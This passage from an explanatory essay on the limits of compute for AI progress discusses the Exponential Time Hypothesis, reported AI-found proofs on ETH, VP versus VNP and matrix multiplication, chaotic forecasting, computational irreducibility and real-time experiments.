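By the same formula, efficiency can make up for much of a flat power supply. A company with a fixed number of gigawatts could upgrade its chips to do 1.28 times as much per watt each year. If better algorithms also tripled its effective compute each year, the total would grow 3.8-fold a year, enough to gain nearly nine points a year. This assumes that algorithms would improve as fast without growing compute for experiments, which is doubtful. A rival with the same algorithms whose power supply doubled every year would gain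 about 13 points a year. After three years it would be almost 14 points ahead, or about one year's progress at the recent pace.

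## Problems that yield little to more compute

A tenfold increase in effective compute, which takes about 11 months on recent trends, helps far more with some problems than with others. Suppose a program solves a puzzle with n on-off switches by trying every combination. That can take 2^n steps, so ten times the compute is enough for only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more switches.

The table compares this with three other ways the number of steps could grow with n. The starting budget is 2^80 steps, about two weeks of work for the largest supercomputers.

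| Steps needed | Largest n within the budget | Largest n with ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 80 | 83 |
| 1.3^n | 211 | 220 |
| 2^√n | 6,400 | 6,942 |
| n³ | 107 million | 230 million |

With a method that takes 2^√n steps, ten times the compute adds about 540 switches instead of three. Replacing the 2^n method with this one adds 6,320 switches with no extra compute. A program that tried every setting of a 6,400-switch puzzle would need 2^6,320 times the original budget, a number with more than 1,900 digits. For problems like this, the algorithm matters far more than the budget, so it is important to know whether a better one can exist.

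### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The standard example of such a puzzle is 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions, each naming three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Like the general route problem, 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would show that P equals NP.

The best methods known before 2026 took roughly 1.3^n steps on even the worst 3-SAT puzzles, far fewer than the 2^n needed to try every setting. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, limits how far such methods can improve. It holds that there is a fixed number c above 1 such that every method needs at least c^n steps on the hardest puzzles. The hypothesis does not specify c, which could be 1.3 or 1.001. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a method that took 2^√n steps would contradict ETH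 without being polynomial.

A second conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, is closer to the claim that computers must try nearly every answer, which is how news reports often described ETH. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT explained that the strong version rules out even a 1.999^n method once the conditions can name any number of switches. Williams never believed it. His attempts to refute it failed, but they gave him good ideas that he could use to solve other problems.

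Researchers used ETH to argue that other problems were hard too. Suppose a program can turn any 3-SAT puzzle with n switches into a scheduling problem with about 10n jobs. A very fast scheduling method would then also solve 3-SAT faster than is possible if ETH is true. Hundreds of papers on networks, databases and biology argue this way, and they all conclude that if ETH is true, solving a particular problem takes at least a certain amount of time.

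### The claimed refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day.

UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the proof, which is an algorithm that counts exactly how many settings satisfy all the conditions. It makes no random choices and needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Its running time is subexponential, meaning that for every c above 1, the number of steps falls below c^n once n is large enough. Counting the solutions also settles whether any exist. Since the algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length, not only for three switches, it would refute the strong hypothesis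 as well.

The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper does, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, but that limit still refutes ETH.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego, who helped formulate ETH, are organising an independent review with Williams. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. A day earlier, a panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives a few people early access and lets a company use their reputations to its advantage.

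Further support came a month later, when Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, researchers outside the companies, posted an 18-page preprint that they call an elementary and self-contained refutation. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reproduces their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used OpenAI's Astra model extensively to learn about the problem and test approaches. If their proof is right, ETH is false even if reviewers find errors in the companies' longer papers. In early December, the refutation was very likely correct, but the review was still going on, so mathematicians would not usually have considered it established yet.

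Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, NDTV reports. The refutation would remove the reason for believing that the problems in those papers are hard, but someone would still have to find a faster method for each one.

### Why a faster algorithm may not be faster in practice

The new algorithms have not sped up any practical computation. Eurasia Review points out that a subexponential running time can still grow faster than every polynomial, and that the announced running times differ from the simple 2^√n used for illustration.

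A method whose running time grows more slowly may also become faster only on very large problems. Suppose a new method takes 2^(100√n) steps, which is subexponential. It overtakes a method that takes 1.3^n steps only when n reaches about 70,000, where both need around 2^26,400 steps. The old method would therefore remain the better choice for every puzzle that anyone could ever solve this way. Later researchers might reduce the 100 to 5, but the first proof of a result rarely has small constants.

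In an AFP interview published by The Standard, Impagliazzo expected "no immediate consequences for almost all people". He did not consider the result a threat to security, though he thought extensions of it might one day require stronger encryption. Williams was more hopeful, saying it could make computing much more efficient in an enormous variety of settings.

### New proofs of hardness

Four weeks after the ETH announcements, the same two companies claimed results in the opposite direction. An algorithm puts an upper limit on the number of steps a problem requires, while a lower bound is a minimum, so its proof must cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

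On 23 November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, and OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later. The conjecture is that the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot be computed with a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the smallest case. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With 13 rows and columns, each has more than six billion terms.

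Root.cz reports that Anthropic's proof passed an outside check by three independently written verifiers. But according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had checked the argument. Experts had not publicly confirmed either company's proof by early December. A Lean check of the main theorem also may not cover every numerical bound in the papers.

The theorem leaves P versus NP open because the two questions concern different tasks. Eurasia Review, drawing on an explanation by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, illustrates this with a salesman's map. If each road has its own algebraic symbol, multiplying the symbols along each possible round trip and adding the products gives an expression that records every trip. A program that only has to decide whether one affordable trip exists does not need to calculate this expression.

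In РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford says the proofs may bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that solving it will probably require new approaches. According to Root.cz, Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

### Matrix multiplication

OpenAI's other lower bound concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of running or training a language model. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the quarters of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this reduces 1.07 billion multiplications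 to 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices to about 2.371, and OpenAI's October manuscripts lowered it to 2.25. Many had hoped to get arbitrarily close to 2, the obvious minimum, since the answer alone contains n² numbers. In a preprint of 24 November, OpenAI claimed that 2.25 is the exact limit. According to the preprint, any exact method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

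The proof works by contradiction. A network of simple operations can check a list for repeated entries by sorting it and comparing neighbours, and mathematicians already knew a minimum size for networks that do this. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an exponent below 2.25 would make it possible to compress many of these networks into one. The compressed network would be smaller than the known minimum, so no such exponent can exist.

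This result is less secure than the refutation of ETH. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the Lean version covers only methods without division and that nobody had announced an independent review. Leaving out division may matter little, since Strassen proved in 1973 that it does not reduce the number of multiplications over the usual number systems. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has claimed that the true exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result.

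Suppose that OpenAI is right. The table shows how much larger the matrices can get with ten times the compute.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Increase in n with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 2.15-fold |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 2.27-fold |
| 2.371 | Best method by 2024 | 2.64-fold |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026, and the claimed limit | 2.78-fold |
| 2 | Minimum before November | 3.16-fold |

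Half a century of improvements to matrix multiplication algorithms has only slightly changed how much a tenfold increase in compute helps, and reaching the theoretical limit would also change it only slightly. Matrix multiplication already needed little compute compared with 3-SAT, so there was less room for improvement.

The limit is also far from current practice. For tables with 1,024 rows, it allows a method with about 3 million multiplications, about 360 times fewer than the school method. AI chips still mostly use the school method because it suits the hardware and methods with fewer multiplications have large overheads. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi quotes an assessment that nobody had yet found a case where the October method was faster in practice. The theorem also covers only exact answers, while AI developers already accept numbers rounded to 8 bits or fewer.

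### Conjectured limits and proven ones

Before October, someone arguing that AI faced hard limits could have cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and most complexity theorists would have agreed. The evidence was that good researchers had tried for 27 years to refute it and failed. That is reasonable evidence about what people can find with their usual methods, but a new kind of researcher can quickly overturn it. The evidence for P ≠ NP is of the same kind, though older and much broader.

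Much of modern encryption also depends on problems that are assumed, but not proven, to be hard. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* reported that US security agencies and companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had urged a rapid move to encryption that resists quantum computers. Their statement referred to recent advances without explaining them, so it is unclear whether another assumption had failed.

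No future model can get around a correct lower bound. If VP ≠ VNP, then no system, however intelligent, will find a polynomial-size formula for the permanent of a table of numbers. But an approximation may be enough. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time method that approximates the permanent as closely as the user likes, provided that the table has no negative entries. For such a table, it may be feasible to compute the permanent to within 0.1% even when computing it exactly would take too long.

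### Hard cases and ordinary cases

These theorems and conjectures concern worst-case hardness, which is how much computation a problem's hardest instances require. Williams said in the same interview that programs solve SAT "all the time in practice", and that engineers depend on them to verify designs. Some of the SAT puzzles these programs solve have millions of switches, far more than the limit of 211 in the 1.3^n row of the earlier table.

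A random 3-SAT puzzle with few conditions per switch has many solutions, so a program soon finds one. If there are a great many conditions per switch, they contradict one another, and the program often detects this early. In experiments since the early 1990s, the hardest random puzzles have been those with about 4.3 conditions per switch, where a solution is about as likely to exist as not. Puzzles from engineering have more structure than random ones. Each part of a circuit interacts with only a few others, and a program can exploit this by remembering which combinations have already failed.

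Genewein and colleagues doubt that worst-case hardness will hold AI back much, because a system can succeed without finding the best possible answer, as chess programs do. Most practical goals, unlike proofs, can also be met with an imperfect answer. A delivery company wants a short route by six in the morning, and an engineer wants a wing lighter than last year's. Eurasia Review suggests that the software should also report how much better the best possible plan could be, so the user can decide whether to keep searching.

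Approximation also has limits. Setting the switches of a 3-SAT puzzle by coin flips takes almost no compute and satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because each condition fails for only one of the eight settings of its three switches. In the 1990s, Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing even slightly more than seven-eighths on every solvable puzzle is as hard as solving the puzzles outright, so no polynomial-time method can do it unless P equals NP.

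Approximate answers are useless for some purposes. A number that almost divides an encryption key does not help a code-breaker. Designers of encryption systems also choose the keys, and they deliberately pick ones that are hard to break. Worst-case results matter more when an opponent can choose the problem than when nature or a customer supplies it.

### Forecasting chaotic systems

Other limits would remain even if every algorithm were perfect. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. If a small error doubles every τ days, then after t days

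error = initial error × 2^(t/τ)

A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size, so

forecast horizon = τ × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

Dividing the initial error by ten adds τ × log₂ 10 to the horizon, where τ is the time it takes errors to double. If errors double every two days, measurements that are ten times better add only 6.6 days. Measurements a thousand times better add 20 days, and measurements a million times better add 40. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used this argument to show why even a superintelligent system could not predict everything.

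The returns are again logarithmic, but the input is measurement instead of compute. Extending the forecast by a year would take 182 doublings of precision, which means data about 10^55 times more precise. If the original instruments located a parcel of air to the nearest millimetre, the new ones would have to locate it to 10^-58 metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. No instrument can do that, and quantum mechanics does not allow a particle's position and speed to both be that exact at once.

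More compute improves weather forecasts even less than more data does. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Making the boxes ten times smaller in each of three dimensions, with time steps ten times shorter to match, takes 10,000 times as many calculations. If the initial error shrinks in proportion to the boxes, ten times the compute extends the forecast by only about 1.7 days, and only if the measurements improve as well.

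The real atmosphere may be less predictable than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones. If he was right, each improvement in the data extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added two days and every later halving added 70% as much as the last, all possible halvings together would add less than seven days.

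Whether chaos matters depends on how fast errors grow compared with how far ahead people want to predict. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but small errors take about five million years to grow by a factor of e. Data ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 11 million years, and the errors grow too slowly to matter when planning a mission to Mars.

### Processes without a shortcut

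In the 1980s, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram described another obstacle to prediction, computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it step by step. A planet's motion on a simple orbit is reducible, because a formula gives its position in a thousand years without calculating the positions in between. Wolfram's favourite candidate for an irreducible process is rule 30, the row of cells whose patterns the language models in Finzi and colleagues' experiment failed to learn.

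Chaos and irreducibility are different. Rule 30 starts from an exactly known row, so there is no measurement error to grow, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation. Starting from a single "on" cell, the pattern widens at every step, so the first n steps involve about n² cells. Ten times the compute therefore lets a direct simulation run for only about 3.2 times as many steps.

More chips don't help much either when each step depends on the one before. A million processors can share the cells of a wide row, but they still have to finish step 500 before they start step 501. For about 20 years, computers have become more powerful mostly by doing more operations at once, rather than by doing each one much faster. This is ideal for training AI models and making repeated attempts at a problem, but it helps far less with a long chain of steps that must run in order.

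Nobody knows how many natural processes are irreducible. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some computations have no large shortcut, but this has not been proved for rule 30. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of its central column takes at least about n steps. Given what happened to ETH, the fact that nobody has found a shortcut is only moderate evidence that none exists.

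People may also not need the details that are hard to predict. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some cellular automata with no known shortcut become predictable if you group the cells into blocks and follow only the blocks. Physicists have ignored such detail for much longer. Nobody can follow the trillions of trillions of molecules in a room, but a formula with three or four terms gives the air pressure from their average behaviour.

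### Experiments that run in real time

More compute can't speed up the process that an experiment measures. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes five years, and a metal part that should last for decades may fail in a way that appears only after decades. If a project required three years of thinking followed by a five-year trial, and AI reduced the thinking to a day, the project would still take just over five years instead of eight.

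In an October post reprinted in Planet Musings (2026), a collection of science blogs, the physicist Matt Strassler writes that even if AI invents seven theories of quantum gravity, it will need experiments to tell which of them describes our universe. He expects that replacing experimental physicists would require great advances in robotics.

His post also gives an example in which some of the time went to thinking and some to waiting. In 1960, Moisey Markov suggested looking for neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, with light detectors deep in a lake or the sea. Waves, storms and glowing sea creatures made this difficult. In 1988, Francis Halzen thought of lowering the detectors into the Antarctic ice, which has none of those problems. His paper with John Learned was very short and contained no mathematics. Halzen then led the team that built a first detector, followed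 by the much larger IceCube, which engineers completed in 2010. A faster thinker might have had Halzen's idea soon after Markov's and saved up to 28 years, if drillers could already have made the holes. The next 22 years, spent building the detectors, would have been much harder to shorten by thinking.

Running experiments side by side can replace some of the waiting. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 each year, there will be about ten cases in a one-year trial with 100,000 patients, as many as in a ten-year trial with 10,000. But a one-year trial of any size can't reveal harm that begins only in the eighth year of treatment. Researchers can sometimes avoid such delays by measuring an early sign, such as a change in the blood that usually comes before the disease, or by studying animals that live only a couple of years. AI could help find these substitutes, but before relying on one,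 researchers must check that it predicts the real outcome, which means waiting for that outcome at least once.

### Statistics and control

Not knowing exactly what will happen often matters less than these limits suggest. An insurer does not know which houses will burn down next year, but it can set its prices if it knows roughly how many will. Weather forecasters similarly run a model many times from slightly different starting states and report the share of runs in which it rains. More compute allows more runs and a better estimate of the risk, even on days when no model could predict whether a particular street will get wet.

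Where people can act on a system, they can correct errors instead of predicting them. Suppose again that errors double every two days. Over 200 days an error doubles 100 times, so predicting the system that far ahead requires a first measurement accurate to about 100 extra binary digits. A controller who measures the system every two days and nudges it back needs only about one extra digit each time. The total amount of information is the same, but it is spread over 100 measurements, so none of them has to be impossibly precise.

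Chaos can reduce the effort needed for control, because a tiny push at the right moment has large effects later. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used small amounts of leftover fuel and several passes by the Moon to redirect the ISEE-3 spacecraft towards a comet, which it reached in 1985. This was possible because they could track the spacecraft throughout and fire its thrusters again if it drifted. Nobody can yet steer a storm this way, so a city in its path has to rely on forecasts and on flood defences strong enough for a range of storms that nobody can predict individually.
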